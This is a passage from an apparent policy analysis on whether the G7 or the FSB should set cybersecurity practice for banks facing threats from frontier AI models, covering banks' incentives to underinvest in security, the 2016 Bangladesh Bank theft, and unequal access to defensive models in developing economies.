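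Adrian and colleagues also argue in the note that banks have a reason to spend less on security than would be best for the system, because a bank that suffers an attack pays for its own losses but not for those of the firms that were waiting for its payments. They conclude that governments need to intervene. If they are right, voluntary guidance such as a list of best practices will help banks that already want to improve and do much less for the others.

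### Can a seven-country group set practice for a global system?

The G7 has some advantages. Its members supervise many of the world's largest banks, and the United States is home to the leading closed-model developers and many of the software companies that banks everywhere depend on. A small group can also agree on a text more quickly than a large one. If G7 members persuaded a major supplier to warn banks about flaws earlier, the supplier's customers in other countries could benefit too.

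A payment can pass through countries that had no part in writing the G7's advice. In the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank, the money was held in a New York account, and good security there did not prevent the loss.

Outside the G7, Australia, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Africa produced their own responses to frontier AI. The FSI paper shows that they reached much the same conclusions without waiting for the G7, so they have little need for another general list. Adrian and colleagues are more worried about emerging and developing economies, because the best defensive tools are spreading unevenly and could leave those countries far more exposed. The main obstacles for these economies are likely to be money, staff and access to the models, which a guidance paper does not provide.

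Even some rich countries had trouble getting access to frontier models. According to the ESRB, the developers' programmes did not reach every EU member state even after expanding. Expecting banks to search their own code with a frontier model is unfair to those that cannot get one.

The FSB has a better claim to set practice worldwide because it brings together authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions and consults about 70 more through regional groups. But its size slows agreement, and its recommendations are not binding either. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervisors, already has principles on critical operations, patching and suppliers, and could add more specific advice to them.

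The Cyber Expert Group's most realistic role is to write a first version of the guidance and pass it to the FSB. It could agree on details that the national papers leave out, such as how many hours a bank should have to patch an internet-facing system once an exploit exists, and what to do if it can't. The FSB could then ask its regional groups which parts smaller banks could manage. A bank in Nairobi with three IT staff would probably need a shorter list of measures and help from a shared security team.
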